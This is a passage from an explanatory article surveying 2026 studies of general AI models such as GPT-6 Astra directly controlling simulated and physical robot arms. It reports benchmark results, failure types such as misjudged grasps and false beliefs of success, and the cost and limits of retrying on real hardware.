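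Some of those failures came from the path planner rather than Astra. The planner occasionally produced an unstable path, and in one episode the arm swept across the table and in front of the camera before Astra received another image. Stopping after 20 steps, about 0.8 seconds, gave Astra a chance to correct such movements. Depth images reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes. The estimated depths could be wrong by tens of centimetres, so Astra probably benefited from seeing which surfaces were nearer as well as from the distances themselves.

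Wang and colleagues also tried giving Astra precomputed affordances, which did not improve its score. With depth taken from the simulator, drawing the affordances on the images lowered the score from 46.0 to 36.7. With estimated depth, drawing them lowered it from 42.4 to 30.9, while showing them in a separate panel left it almost unchanged at 42.1. Astra may not have needed the affordances, or the marks may have covered details it needed. Some highlighting also worsened the performance of the trained controllers in Affordance2Action.

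Most of the remaining failures in the best version were specific to one task, such as a plan that didn't suit the arm, an accidental knock or an object slipping out of the gripper. The first of these is a misjudged affordance, in the category "unfit for the object's state or the robot's body", so better software had not eliminated misjudged affordances.

The harness matters on other benchmarks too. On RoboLab-120, a simulated set of pick-and-place tasks, *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports 83.3% success with Astra. The strongest earlier system in its comparison also used Astra and reached about 57%. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a system using Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.6%, compared with 51.0% for the best trained policy. It also describes a system using an open-weight model that scored 31.39 on RoboDojo, slightly above Astra's original 28.97, though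 in its own evaluation of only 252 episodes. So by November direct control no longer depended on one company's model, at least in simulation.

### Soup in the basket, mugs on the table

*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) compared six general models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks for a single simulated arm. Each model attempted every task ten times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 1,800 episodes in all. The models received two camera images per turn and had up to 80 turns. The prompt gave general advice, such as grasping a stable part the way a person would, but no hints about particular tasks.

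Astra did best, with 44% at high effort, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 43%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 33%, and GPT-6 Luna never succeeded. These are the results by task:

| Task | All models and effort levels | GPT-6 Astra, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese and butter in the basket | 58% | 10 of 10 |
| Soup and tomato sauce in the basket | 55% | 9 of 10 |
| Soup and cream cheese in the basket | 50% | 9 of 10 |
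| Turn on the stove, put a moka pot on it | 33% | 8 of 10 |
| Both moka pots on the stove | 12% | 6 of 10 |
| Bowl in the bottom drawer, close it | 7% | 2 of 10 |
| Book in the back of the caddy | 7% | 0 of 10 |
| Mug in the microwave, close it | 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Mug on a plate, pudding to its right | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Two mugs on two plates | 0% | 0 of 10 |

Weak models lower the figures in the middle column, so the right-hand column is a better guide to what a leading model can do. Its results are closer to complete success or complete failure. Astra put things in the basket in 28 of 30 attempts but failed every attempt at four other tasks.

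Espinola and colleagues attribute the low scores to precise spatial arrangements and complicated sequences of steps. That fits the drawer and the microwave, but putting two mugs on two plates doesn't sound much harder than putting two moka pots on a stove. The three tasks with the lowest scores all involve a mug, and the 18 configurations succeeded at them only once in 540 attempts. A basket is also a much easier target than a plate. The mugs may have been hard to hold, since the gripper opens to only about 8 cm and might have to take a mug by its rim or handle. The success rates don't show whether the models misjudged the mugs' affordances for grasping or held the mugs well but lacked the precision to put them down on target.

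More reasoning usually helped. Astra rose from 28% at low effort to 44% at high effort, and Opus 5.5 from 9% to 33%, though the older Opus 5 fell from 10% to 6%. An episode with Astra at high effort cost about $7, compared with less than $2 for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Moves that stopped short

The arm in these tests often fell short of where the model sent it. Espinola and colleagues compared each target with the gripper's position at the next turn. Depending on the model, moves covered an average of 64% to 72% of the commanded distance, and 21% to 36% of moves covered less than half.

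Suppose a model has correctly located a drawer handle 10 cm from the gripper, but each move covers only 68% of the intended distance. The first move leaves the gripper 3.2 cm short, enough to miss the handle. Repeating the same target leaves it about 1 cm short, and a third attempt about 3 mm. A model that keeps repeating the target can therefore still reach the handle, but it takes three turns to make a movement that should have taken one.

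If the gripper closes too early, the label is "imprecise execution", even though the judgement about the handle was right. The controller is only partly to blame, because the prompt included a warning to check whether the gripper had arrived, and every turn reported its actual position. The models varied widely in how often they noticed incomplete moves. When they stopped an episode themselves, they had to write down what would have been useful to know at the start. Incomplete moves came up in 91% of Opus 5's notes on failed episodes, 42% of Astra's and 16% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

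According to one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, three problems occurred in a single episode: forward moves near the table stopped short and tilted the wrist, the point where the gripper would close was near the top of the wrist camera's image rather than in the centre, and pushing the stove's control straight on didn't reliably work. Only the last problem concerns what the object affords. The notes are the models' own explanations and may be wrong, but the measured distances confirm that the forward moves stopped short.

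### From 5.5% in July

Direct control was far weaker a few months earlier. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in July, tested models on 40 LIBERO tasks. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview scored highest. Improvement was easier to see in the study's measures of partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than Opus 4 and 4.1, although it rarely finished the task.

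Part of the rise to 44% in October may come from the interface, since the two studies used different tasks and commands. Berman and colleagues found that a change to the interface raised Mythos Preview from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. They added a cursor, a small red cross that the model could move over the gripper camera's image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects hardly helped. The identity and distance of a chosen point are much of what part grounding has to supply.

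RoboDojo measures progress more cleanly because GPT-5.5 and Astra used the same interface there, so the rise from 0.88% to 22.48% must come from the newer model. Extra reasoning also seems to have become more useful. In July it made no major difference to how well the Claude models controlled the arm, but in October it more than tripled Opus 5.5's success rate.

### Depth, touch and planning ahead

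Zhou and colleagues varied the information Astra received on four difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, cameras and wording. With colour images alone, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of 40 attempts. Adding the cameras' positions and lens settings, which link points in an image to places in the room, raised this to 60.0%. A full depth map raised it to 67.5%. When Astra had to estimate distances itself, its average error in three examples was between 1.9 and 3.8 cm, which is accurate enough to approach a basket but not to insert a key.

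Touch helped even more in a separate simulated test of tasks such as plugging in an HDMI cable. Astra succeeded in 14% of 100 attempts with ordinary images, 30% when it also saw pictures from touch sensors in the gripper, and 50% when it received the measured forces as text. The numbers may have been easier for the model to use because pictures from a touch sensor look nothing like ordinary photographs.

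The study then sorted 164 tasks from five benchmarks by what they demanded, and included demonstrations in the prompt. Astra succeeded in 73% of trials that depended on understanding the task, but in only 33% to 36% of those that needed long sequences, complicated motions or precision. The mix of benchmarks exaggerates this gap. Most of the understanding trials came from LIBERO-Plus, where Astra did well at nearly everything, while almost half the precision trials used a humanoid with multi-fingered hands, which it controlled badly. On RoboDojo alone, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 31% for understanding and between 9% and 17% for the other three categories. Understanding the task was therefore not enough for a high success rate, even on the tasks meant to test it.

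To separate the two better, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion, which has simple instructions but requires awkward movements. In one task, the robot must turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening. In another, it must carry a mango past a vase. Astra succeeded in four of 36 scenes (11.1%) without demonstrations. Its failures included jamming the bar near the opening and knocking over the vase.

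These count as "wrong motion", but other cases come closer to misjudged affordances. When Astra had to put a mug in a microwave, it kept trying to grasp the mug from above, where the open door was in the way. Grasping a mug from above often works, but it didn't suit this scene. The same may have happened in some of the LIBERO-10 attempts with the microwave.

In another task, Astra opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, and the open drawer then blocked its way to the bowl. Unlike the early VirtualHome planners, Astra included the step of opening things, but it didn't account for how the open drawer would change what it could reach. More accurate gripper control would not have prevented this failure of physical foresight.

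### Sharing control with a trained policy

Direct control is also slow. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, RoboDojo episodes took 28 minutes on average, more than ten times as long as with the trained policies they timed.

Alternatively, Astra can choose the target and position the gripper, then let a trained policy handle the contact. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested this with a VLA called π0.5 and reports 48% success on a subset of RoboDojo. Across 50 attempts with each method, shared control used 625 million tokens (about 12 million per attempt), while direct control used 1.13 billion (about 23 million per attempt).

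The division of work resembles SayCan's, except that Astra can see the scene and take over the arm. Its success also depends on how well the general model chooses when to override the policy. In July, every model that Berman and colleagues put in charge of a VLA did worse on the standard LIBERO tasks than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, fell further below the VLA's performance than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overrode the VLA too often.

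## FailBench and repeated attempts: noticing and correcting a failed action

A robot that misjudges an object can often still finish the task if it notices the failure and tries again. If each attempt has a 53% chance of success, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to about 90%, provided the robot recognises every failure. If it recognises only 60% of its failures and treats the rest as successes, the rate rises to only 72%, and the robot wrongly treats 26% of tasks as finished.

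### Judging a recorded attempt

*FailBench*, from September 2026, tests this judgement separately from robot control. The researchers collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used physical robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the others. Thirteen models received the instruction and recording for each attempt and had to answer whether it succeeded.

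The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. A program that always answers "success" gets every success right and every failure wrong, so it scores 0.50.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 |
| Guardian, the best detector trained on robot failures | 0.63 |
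| Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest general model | 0.53 |
| Always the same answer | 0.50 |

The five detectors trained specifically on robot failures all did worse than the models they were built from. This may be because each was trained on one laboratory's recordings, often of staged mistakes, and then tested on other robots and other kinds of failure.

Accuracy depended mostly on what the model had to see to judge the outcome. The models were nearly perfect when they could tell from which object had moved, but did little better than guessing when they had to tell whether two things had touched. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact, where a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that has gone in.

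More reasoning didn't correct the models' bias towards declaring success. Their reasoning tended to be longer when their answers were wrong, perhaps partly because hard cases prompted more reasoning. Cropping the recording to the area that decided the outcome raised the best model's score slightly, by about 2.4 points, and required no training.

GPT-6 Astra was not among the 13 models. It may well do better, since its verdicts in *AgentRoboCritic* were accurate, although it had notes there that made each result easier to check.

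### Finished, according to the model

In the LIBERO-10 tests, the models controlling a robot arm could end an episode by declaring the task done. They did so in 287 of the 1,800 episodes, and Espinola and colleagues explain that every declaration was wrong. The simulator checked the goal after each small movement and ended the episode as soon as the robot reached it, so a model got another turn only if the task was unfinished. The count therefore doesn't measure how often the models would have recognised a real success.

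In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. It put in the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup, then declared the task done while the soup was still on the table. Choosing the ketchup counts as "wrong part", and declaring the task done counts as "false belief of success". The prompt had told the models to declare success only when the latest images clearly showed the requested result, so that instruction doesn't reliably prevent this error.

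*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a subtler case, in which Astra had to hang a mug on a peg. In the robot's head camera image, the mug's handle overlapped the peg, and Astra concluded that the mug was hanging. It never confirmed that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. When Astra later tried to pick it up, it took the closing of the gripper as proof of contact, although the fingers hadn't touched the mug. A single image may look the same whether the peg is through the handle or behind it. A second viewpoint or a gentle tug would usually show which it is.

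Knowing that a task is unfinished doesn't always help either. In a jigsaw task, Astra reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle but noted that the episode had not ended. It kept adjusting the pieces to close the remaining gaps and pulled them apart instead.

The jigsaw case also shows how a simulator can help a model notice a failure. If an episode ends automatically on success, a model that gets another turn can infer that something is still wrong, even when the images look right. A robot in a kitchen gets no such signal, so simulated tests probably overstate how much a robot can gain from extra attempts.

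### Studying demonstrations before the test

Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when researchers gave it demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps. The demonstrations worked as follows:

1. Before the test, Astra studied ten recorded demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. The eight open-ended tasks had no demonstrations of their own, so they shared one study of the 340 recordings from the other tasks.
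2. It wrote a knowledge package containing instructions, example motions, reference images, checks for success and remedies for common failures. The package also included short programs for adapting a stored motion to a new scene.
3. The researchers froze the package. Every test episode started in a new session with the same package, and nothing carried over from one episode to the next.
4. During an episode, Astra typically read the instructions, retrieved a suitable motion, adapted it and compared the result with the reference images.

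The model's weights never changed, but this is no longer zero-shot use, because a package can record where to hold an object, which way a part moves and what a completed action looks like. Results with packages therefore measure both Astra's own commonsense and how well it uses affordance information from demonstrations.

The best test of the packages used SIMPLE, a benchmark for a simulated humanoid. Across 120 episodes with the standard step limit, success rose from 70.8% without packages to 90.8% with them. In the episodes that Astra completed both with and without the packages, they cut the average number of steps from 377 to 210.

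### Ten times as many steps

RoboDojo normally allows between 200 and 1,900 control steps, depending on the task, which is only 8 to 76 seconds of movement. In the extended test, an unfinished episode continued from wherever the robot had left the objects. These are Astra's success rates with knowledge packages, in percent, over 210 episodes:

| Type of task | Standard limit | Up to ten times the limit |
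|---|---|---|
| Generalization to varied scenes | 28.3 | 75.0 |
| Precision | 15.0 | 87.5 |
| Long sequences | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Memory | 70.0 | 96.7 |
| Open-ended instructions | 15.0 | 67.5 |
| All 42 tasks | 27.6 | 81.9 |

Astra's successes at tower building rose from zero to four out of five episodes. It also completed the mahjong task in all five episodes, after never completing it in the first RoboDojo study. Astra could evidently have avoided many of its earlier failures with enough time to correct a grasp or finish moving.

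The extra steps seem to have mattered more than the packages. At the standard limit, Astra scored 27.6% with packages, not far above the 22.5% it reached in the first study without demonstrations. Memory tasks were an exception, where it scored 70.0% with packages and 38.7% without. On open-ended tasks the packages may have lowered Astra's score, which was 15.0% with a package from other tasks and 31.0% without one. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different software.

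Nobody ran RoboDojo with the longer limit and no packages, but two other benchmarks help separate the effect of the limit from that of the packages. On RoboLab, which provides no demonstrations, the longer limit alone raised success from 57.1% to 69.2%. On 80 SIMPLE episodes, it brought success to 98.8% both with and without packages, and demonstrations mainly helped Astra finish sooner. Demonstrations may matter more on RoboDojo's precision tasks, where repeating a poor approach could use up any number of steps.

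If Astra had an independent 27.6% chance of success in each stretch of standard length, its success rate over ten stretches would have been 1 − 0.724¹⁰ ≈ 96%. The actual rate was 81.9%, because some tasks were much harder than others and because a failed attempt can leave the objects in a worse state for the next one. This rate is not comparable with the leaderboard scores of trained policies, which had only the standard limit.

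Episodes were expensive to run, averaging 12.5 million tokens and 55 minutes of computation at the standard limit, and 38.6 million tokens and more than three and a half hours with the extension. At the researchers' rough price of a dollar per million tokens, an extended episode cost about $39, not counting around half an hour of preparation for most tasks. The hardest tasks used the most tokens and time, with episodes of storing a laptop and headphones averaging 138 million tokens and almost 19 hours. None of those episodes succeeded.

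### When one demonstration made things worse

In the first RoboDojo study, Zhang and colleagues found that demonstrations did not help. They gave Astra a single recording of the same task with the objects in a different layout. Across the same 340 combinations of task and layout, success fell from 22.9% in its earlier attempts to 17.9% with a demonstration made of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with a text description. The first drop could be chance, but the second is probably too large for that.

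Demonstrations barely helped on the 15 of 34 tasks that Astra never completed without one. Across 150 episodes of these tasks, it succeeded twice with the images and never with the text. On the other 19 tasks, demonstrations reduced its successes from 78 to 59 with the images and 44 with the text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may add little when a task is hard because it requires precision, or that Astra may have copied positions that didn't fit the new layout. They tested neither explanation. The second would help explain why knowledge packages worked better. With ten demonstrations, Astra could compare layouts and identify which positions changed, and its programs adjusted stored motions to the scene. The packages also contained success checks and remedies, which a recording alone doesn't provide.

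Even so, the difference between 81.9% and 17.9% greatly exaggerates the advantage of the packages, since only one of the two tests had the longer limit. When both tests used the standard limit, the scores were 27.6% and 17.9%, on overlapping but not identical sets of tasks.

### Flipped cameras and reversed controls

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra could correct itself within an episode when something had gone wrong with the robot. They chose eight layouts of a pick-up task that Astra had already solved and ran one episode of each with every disturbance:

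| Disturbance | Successes out of eight |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Camera images flipped top to bottom | 8 |
| Camera images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 |
| Each movement shifted at random, by 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Coordinate directions reversed | 4 |

The prompt didn't explain the disturbances, although the allowed coordinate ranges changed when the directions were reversed. In one mirrored episode, Astra first prepared to use the wrong arm for a pair of scissors, then wrote that the images showed the right arm beside the scissors and changed arms. In a successful episode with reversed coordinates, it noted that it had got forwards and backwards the wrong way round.

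Some of these successes may have come from repeated attempts and luck, but the written notes suggest that Astra sometimes worked out what was wrong. Eight episodes per row are too few to rank the disturbances. Position errors were unusually easy to notice because the gripper's distance from its target was reported after each move. Astra had no comparable measurement of whether a mug was hanging from a peg.

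### Reviewing the moves of a trained policy

Astra can also look for mistakes before the robot moves. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* paired it with π0.5, a VLA further trained on RoboDojo. In one arrangement, Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carried them out without review. In another, π0.5 proposed gripper movements, and Astra accepted, changed or rejected them before the robot moved.

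| Who controls the robot | Success rate | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | None from Astra |
| π0.5, with subgoals from Astra but no review | 5.83% | 0.39 million |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.56 million |
| π0.5, with Astra reviewing each move | 23.61% | 7.66 million |
| π0.5, with Astra reviewing four moves at a time | 25.83% | 2.80 million |
| Astra alone, with knowledge packages | 29.67% | 9.57 million |
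| π0.5, with Astra's review and knowledge packages | 54.17% | 19.33 million |

Setting subgoals for π0.5 made no measurable difference. The second arrangement worked much better, probably because Astra could stop a bad movement before it displaced anything. Reviewing four moves at a time cost about a third as much as reviewing each one and did not lower the success rate. Adding the packages roughly doubled the success rate at the standard step limit but used almost seven times as many tokens.

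Astra also did better when a second AI agent judged the result of each action and suggested whether to continue, adjust or retry. Without π0.5 or any demonstrations, its success rate rose from 15.56% to 24.72%, with only 7% more tokens. Each version ran only three times per task, so the difference between 24.72% and 25.83% is too small to be meaningful, but the rise from 15.56% is large enough to take seriously.

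The 15.56% is lower than Astra's 22.48% in the first study, even though both figures weight the five types of task equally. The teams connected Astra to the robot with different software, and this one ran 126 episodes instead of 2,100, so chance may also have played a part. Small changes to the software had effects of similar size. For example, letting Astra choose up to four movements per turn instead of one raised the score to 20.00%. The 15.56% is useful mainly as a baseline for the other rows of the table. The 29.67% comes from the same 210 episodes as the earlier 27.6%, but it weights each type of task equally, while the 27.6% weights each task equally.

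*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, by a team at the robotics company Galbot, tested a similar pairing of Astra with π0.5. The pair had a 48% success rate on ten RoboDojo tasks, compared with 26% for Astra alone. About 86% of the control steps in the paired runs followed π0.5's proposals. The team deliberately chose mostly tasks that π0.5 did badly on, so neither rate is an estimate for the whole benchmark.

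The pair earned more partial credit than Astra alone at putting bottles in a bin (100 to 36) and folding clothes (100 to 40). Astra alone did better at sorting objects into categories (100 to 71). Proposals from π0.5 helped with practised movements, but Astra apparently didn't need them once it had identified where each object belonged.

On ten RoboLab tasks, Astra paired with π0.5 did no better than Astra alone, succeeding in 46 of 50 attempts, compared with 49 of 50. These were mostly simple pick-and-place tasks, and this version of π0.5 had not trained on them. Alone, π0.5 succeeded in only 18 of 50 attempts. Pairing is therefore most useful when the trained policy already moves well in that kind of task.

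Even with review, a model can still wrongly report success. In Galbot's tests with simulated multi-fingered hands, Astra reported that it had placed an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side.

### Spills, dropped parts and lost progress

More time helps only if the robot can still complete the task. On RoboDojo, Astra succeeded at pouring liquid into a cup in three episodes in five, both with the standard step limit and with a limit ten times as high. In one failed episode, the cup tipped over early and the liquid spilled onto the table. Astra stood the cup up and resumed pouring, but it couldn't put the spilled liquid back, and the episode ended with most of the extra steps unused.

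A dropped part can also end a task. In an assembly task, a peg slipped out of the hand and fell to the floor. Astra judged it to be out of reach, parked the arms and stopped. This was sensible because more attempts could not have finished the task. Protective stops and worn or overheated parts also limit how often a physical robot can retry.

Astra sometimes undid its own progress. In one laptop episode, it stored the laptop, correctly judged how the headphones should hang, and put them on their stand. It then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off the stand and never got them back on.

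Trained policies have similar trouble. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which such policies had failed but could still have finished the task. They sorted these situations by the repair required and tested six policies starting from them. When repeating the failed action was enough, the best policy in each group of tasks succeeded between 39% and 57% of the time. When the robot first had to clear or restore something else in the scene, the best success rates were between 0% and 12%. All six policies did much worse on this second kind of repair, although two of them have identical scores in several places, which may be a copying error.

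Liu and colleagues' categories fit Astra's failures quite well, although the group did not test Astra. A missed grasp requires another attempt at the same action, while a blocked path requires a new plan.

### A home without demonstrations

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes tests in a simulated one-bedroom apartment, built as a prototype for future benchmarks. Astra was given a description of the robot's body and asked to do tasks such as making breakfast, but it no longer received demonstrations. Time in the apartment now also passed while it was thinking.

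Time spent thinking had physical consequences. Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and Astra didn't turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred. In another episode, Astra opened the fridge to put away milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. A check of the final scene would not have revealed this, because the door was closed by the end.

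Other failures came from misjudging how to use a fixture. To get bacon from the fridge, Astra held the door open with one arm, but the door was between the other arm and the shelf. When Astra let go to reach inside, the door swung shut. Astra needed to move the robot's base, so the plan was "unfit for the object's state or the robot's body". At the sink, Astra needed to turn the handle of a running tap but kept pushing it, a "wrong motion", until water overflowed onto the floor.

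In both cases, Astra could see that the action hadn't worked, but it repeated and adjusted the same movement. These are only a few selected episodes, and the researchers report no success rates for the apartment. A possible reason for the difference from the earlier benchmarks is that demonstrations there had already shown Astra how the fixtures moved and where the robot should stand.

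## GPT-6 Astra on physical robots

In simulation, recorded demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps brought Astra's success rate on RoboDojo to 81.9%. Both are harder to provide on a physical robot, because someone has to steer the robot through a task to record a demonstration, and a failed attempt can break something. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* therefore includes trials on eight physical robots without demonstrations. The standard limit was 60 minutes per attempt, but four of the robots ran without it.

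The eight robots were three single arms with grippers, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair with multi-fingered hands, two wheeled robots with arms, and a humanoid. Astra received camera images, the robot's measured position and some written background, but had no ready-made skills such as "pick" or "insert". A person judged success from the physical result, regardless of what Astra reported.

| Task | Successes |
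|---|---|
| Rigid pick-and-place, several robots | 17 of 18 |
| Folding a garment, Franka 3 arm | 2 of 4 |
| Folding clothes, PiPER arm | 3 of 3 |
| Inserting a plug, three single arms | 0 of 11 |
| Navigation and search, wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |

The paper doesn't break down the 18 pick-and-place attempts by task. The total fits six attempts at stacking blocks, three each at stacking tape rolls, nesting containers and grasping a toy with a multi-fingered hand, and three by the humanoid at picking up a plush toy, one of which failed. If that is right, at least one of the objects wasn't rigid, and the multi-fingered hand was following a grasping script written by a person. The blocks and tape rolls provide the clearest evidence, since all nine attempts succeeded without advice about where to hold anything. But these objects are easy to hold, so they are a weak test of choosing the right part.

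The folding results can't be compared across robots because each robot's operator applied a different standard. The PiPER's operator accepted a smaller, layered packet of cloth even if it was wrinkled, and accepted one fold after the attempt had run out of time.

The two-armed robot with grippers succeeded in all 14 reported runs across 12 tasks, including folding a T-shirt and stacking towel rolls into a pyramid. The researchers describe these runs as demonstrations of what Astra can do. They are evidence that Astra can do these tasks, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

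The navigation tasks mostly tested abilities other than reasoning about affordances. The robot had one uncalibrated camera, no map and no collision detection, and Astra sometimes forgot that it had already reached its goal. When told to pass a chair on the left, Astra kept checking which side it was on and got lost in some attempts.

### What the prompt had already settled

The prompt for nesting containers with the PiPER included guidance on each step and suggested holding a cup by its wall or rim. Unless the prompt named other places to hold, Astra kept trying to grasp a cup by its handle, even when the gripper could reach the handle only awkwardly or not at all.

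The handle is the right choice for a person, and usually for a robot too. Here it was "unfit for the object's state or the robot's body" because the arm couldn't reach it from where it was. The smaller gripper that Yaseen and colleagues tested had a similar problem with mugs. Astra kept trying the handle even though the repeated failures were evidence that it was the wrong choice.

The three successful nestings therefore show that Astra can grasp a rim, but not that it would have chosen the rim without the hint. Astra still chose the exact point and the angle of the gripper. The researchers give no success rate without the hint, and a fair test of Astra's own affordance knowledge would run the task both with and without it.

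There is such a comparison for the multi-fingered hands, though it tests more than affordances:

| Task and source of the grasping code | Successes |
|---|---|
| Toy, code written by Astra | 0 of 3 |
| Toy, script written by a person | 3 of 3 |
| Bottle, script written by a person | 1 of 3 |

A fourth attempt with Astra's own code also failed, even with a hint from a person. The one success with the bottle came after human feedback in the last ten minutes. A grasping script probably has to specify how the hand approaches and when the fingers close, as well as where they go. Astra may have been able to identify where to hold a toy but not to coordinate the fingers.

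Other robots came with less revealing background information, such as joint limits, camera positions and the manufacturer's manuals. For the Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled robot with two arms, Astra wrote a description of the robot by reading the documentation and testing the sensors without moving the robot. It noted a message format that differed from the one in the manufacturer's guide.

That robot also had to find a washing machine and press a button. The researchers counted both attempts as successes because it pressed the "Warm" button, although the wash cycle didn't start in either. They blame the machine, which needs someone to press "Start" soon afterwards and which showed a fault code in one attempt. Astra followed the instruction, but both attempts would have failed if the goal had been to wash clothes. Astra could not have worked out this machine's sequence from the general knowledge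 that buttons are for pressing.

### A flower, a vase and a spare camera

Putting a plastic flower into a vase needs very little commonsense about objects beyond knowing that the stem goes into the mouth of the vase. The hard part is finding the mouth while holding the flower.

The Franka 3 has one arm with a camera on its wrist, and a second camera further away. Its gripper held the stem upright from above. Because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, it couldn't see the mouth of the vase below the flower, and no other camera gave a close view. Astra never saw the opening during the insertion, and the flower ended up beside the vase. The closest label is "wrong location", since Astra identified the right part of the vase but not its position.

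The two-armed robot had the same problem at first. The wrist camera on the arm with the flower showed only the stem. Astra then did the following:

1. It kept the flower in one gripper.
2. It moved the free arm until that arm's wrist camera had the mouth of the vase in view.
3. It used the new view to guide the stem in.

The whole attempt took 21 minutes. The free arm never had to touch anything, because its job was to carry a camera.

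The researchers point out that a robot would rarely learn this from demonstrations, because a person steering a robot usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to move a camera out of the way of a flower. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra do much the same in simulation, where it moved the camera on its other wrist to look at a rack while holding a test tube. But their prompt had advised using an idle wrist camera, so Astra may not have thought of it on its own. The background listed for the two-armed robot with the flower contains no such advice.

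The evidence is still only one attempt on each of two different robots, and the failed attempt isn't in the Franka's results table. The camera is a convincing explanation, but a better test would use the two-armed robot again with the free arm's camera off.

Poor visibility also contributed to the 11 failures with the plug. On the PiPER, the pins and the socket were hard to see, and the arm couldn't easily reach positions with a clear view of them. On the Franka Panda, another single arm, some of the trouble began when Astra picked up the plug without checking whether it could insert it from that grip, the same kind of mistake as holding a drill by its bit.

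One of the Panda's failed attempts ended more sensibly than many of Astra's failures in simulation, without a "false belief of success". After 117 tool calls and 10.6 million tokens, Astra detected that each small push was moving the plug less than the last. It backed off by 2.2 mm and reported that it couldn't confirm the insertion.

### Why the robot can't simply keep trying

Astra corrects mistakes on physical robots. When the PiPER knocked the bowl it was supposed to put a container in, Astra detected the bowl's new position, lifted the container and lined it up again. When the gripper closed on nothing during a fold, Astra grasped the cloth again. But several things limit how many corrections a real robot can make.

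Many arms stop automatically when they meet more resistance than they should. With thin cloth, the Franka 3's gripper easily touched the table, which halted the robot and usually ended the attempt. When a first push with the plug failed, the plug typically hit the socket, with the same effect. On the PiPER, two of the three plug attempts ended in a collision fault in one joint. Astra couldn't recover from faults like these, and on the Panda it declared the task failed. In a simulator, it could usually have continued.

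Motors can also overheat and end an attempt before it reaches its step limit. The multi-fingered hand's joints stalled under load as Astra repeated its grasps. Astra could not measure that load directly, and its only safeguard was a temperature limit it had set for itself. The attempt stopped when the hand reached that limit, 62°C. On the Galaxea, an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect four flowers, one after a single flower and the other before any had been collected.

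On the humanoid, a Unitree G1, a typical request to Astra took about 25 seconds, and waiting for the model took up roughly 90% of each run. Picking up the plush toy and dropping it back on the table took 75 minutes in one successful attempt and 88 in the other. Both would have failed under the standard 60-minute limit. The longest successful run, in which the Panda arm folded a cloth, took 196 minutes. An operator approved each of that arm's movements, which presumably slowed the run.

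At 25 seconds per request, a robot can make at most 144 requests in an hour, even if it moves instantly. The extended RoboDojo episodes took more than three hours on average, so most of that extra correction would not fit into an hour on a real robot. Longer runs also require more supervision and cause more wear.

The humanoid's movements were inaccurate as well. In one successful attempt, all 26 arm movements either stalled short of their targets or timed out, with a typical joint error of about 4 degrees. If a single shoulder joint is off by that much, a hand half a metre away misses by about 3.5 cm. A plush toy is large and soft enough to grasp despite a miss that large, but a plug isn't. In the failed attempt, the toy fell off the table, and the robot couldn't reach it because the researchers had locked its legs and waist.

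### Tests that damaged equipment

Zhang and colleagues also planned to run Astra through RoboDojo's official physical-robot tests, which accompany the simulated benchmark. They stopped because Astra repeatedly gave physically unreasonable or unsafe commands. Some of these commands damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

They kept 33 attempts at 12 tasks from around the time of the stop. Only one attempt, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely. Four others earned partial credit, three at stacking bowls and one at storing something in a safe. The remaining 28 scored zero, although the recordings often show the arm approaching, gripping or carrying an object. Astra failed all three attempts at putting objects into a basket and all four at standing bottles upright.

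Testing stopped before Astra had attempted all 18 tasks, so 1 in 33 isn't its success rate on real robots. The best of the three trained policies listed for comparison was tested on the full set and succeeded in 24.4% of attempts.

The results differ sharply from those on the other team's two-armed robot, although both groups used Piper arms. One group reports a successful run at putting toy blocks into a basket, and the other reports three failures at a very similar task. The first group published runs that worked, while the second kept a sample from a campaign that had gone wrong. Differences in the software and the objects could also matter. A reader who saw only one of the two papers would badly misjudge how reliable Astra is.

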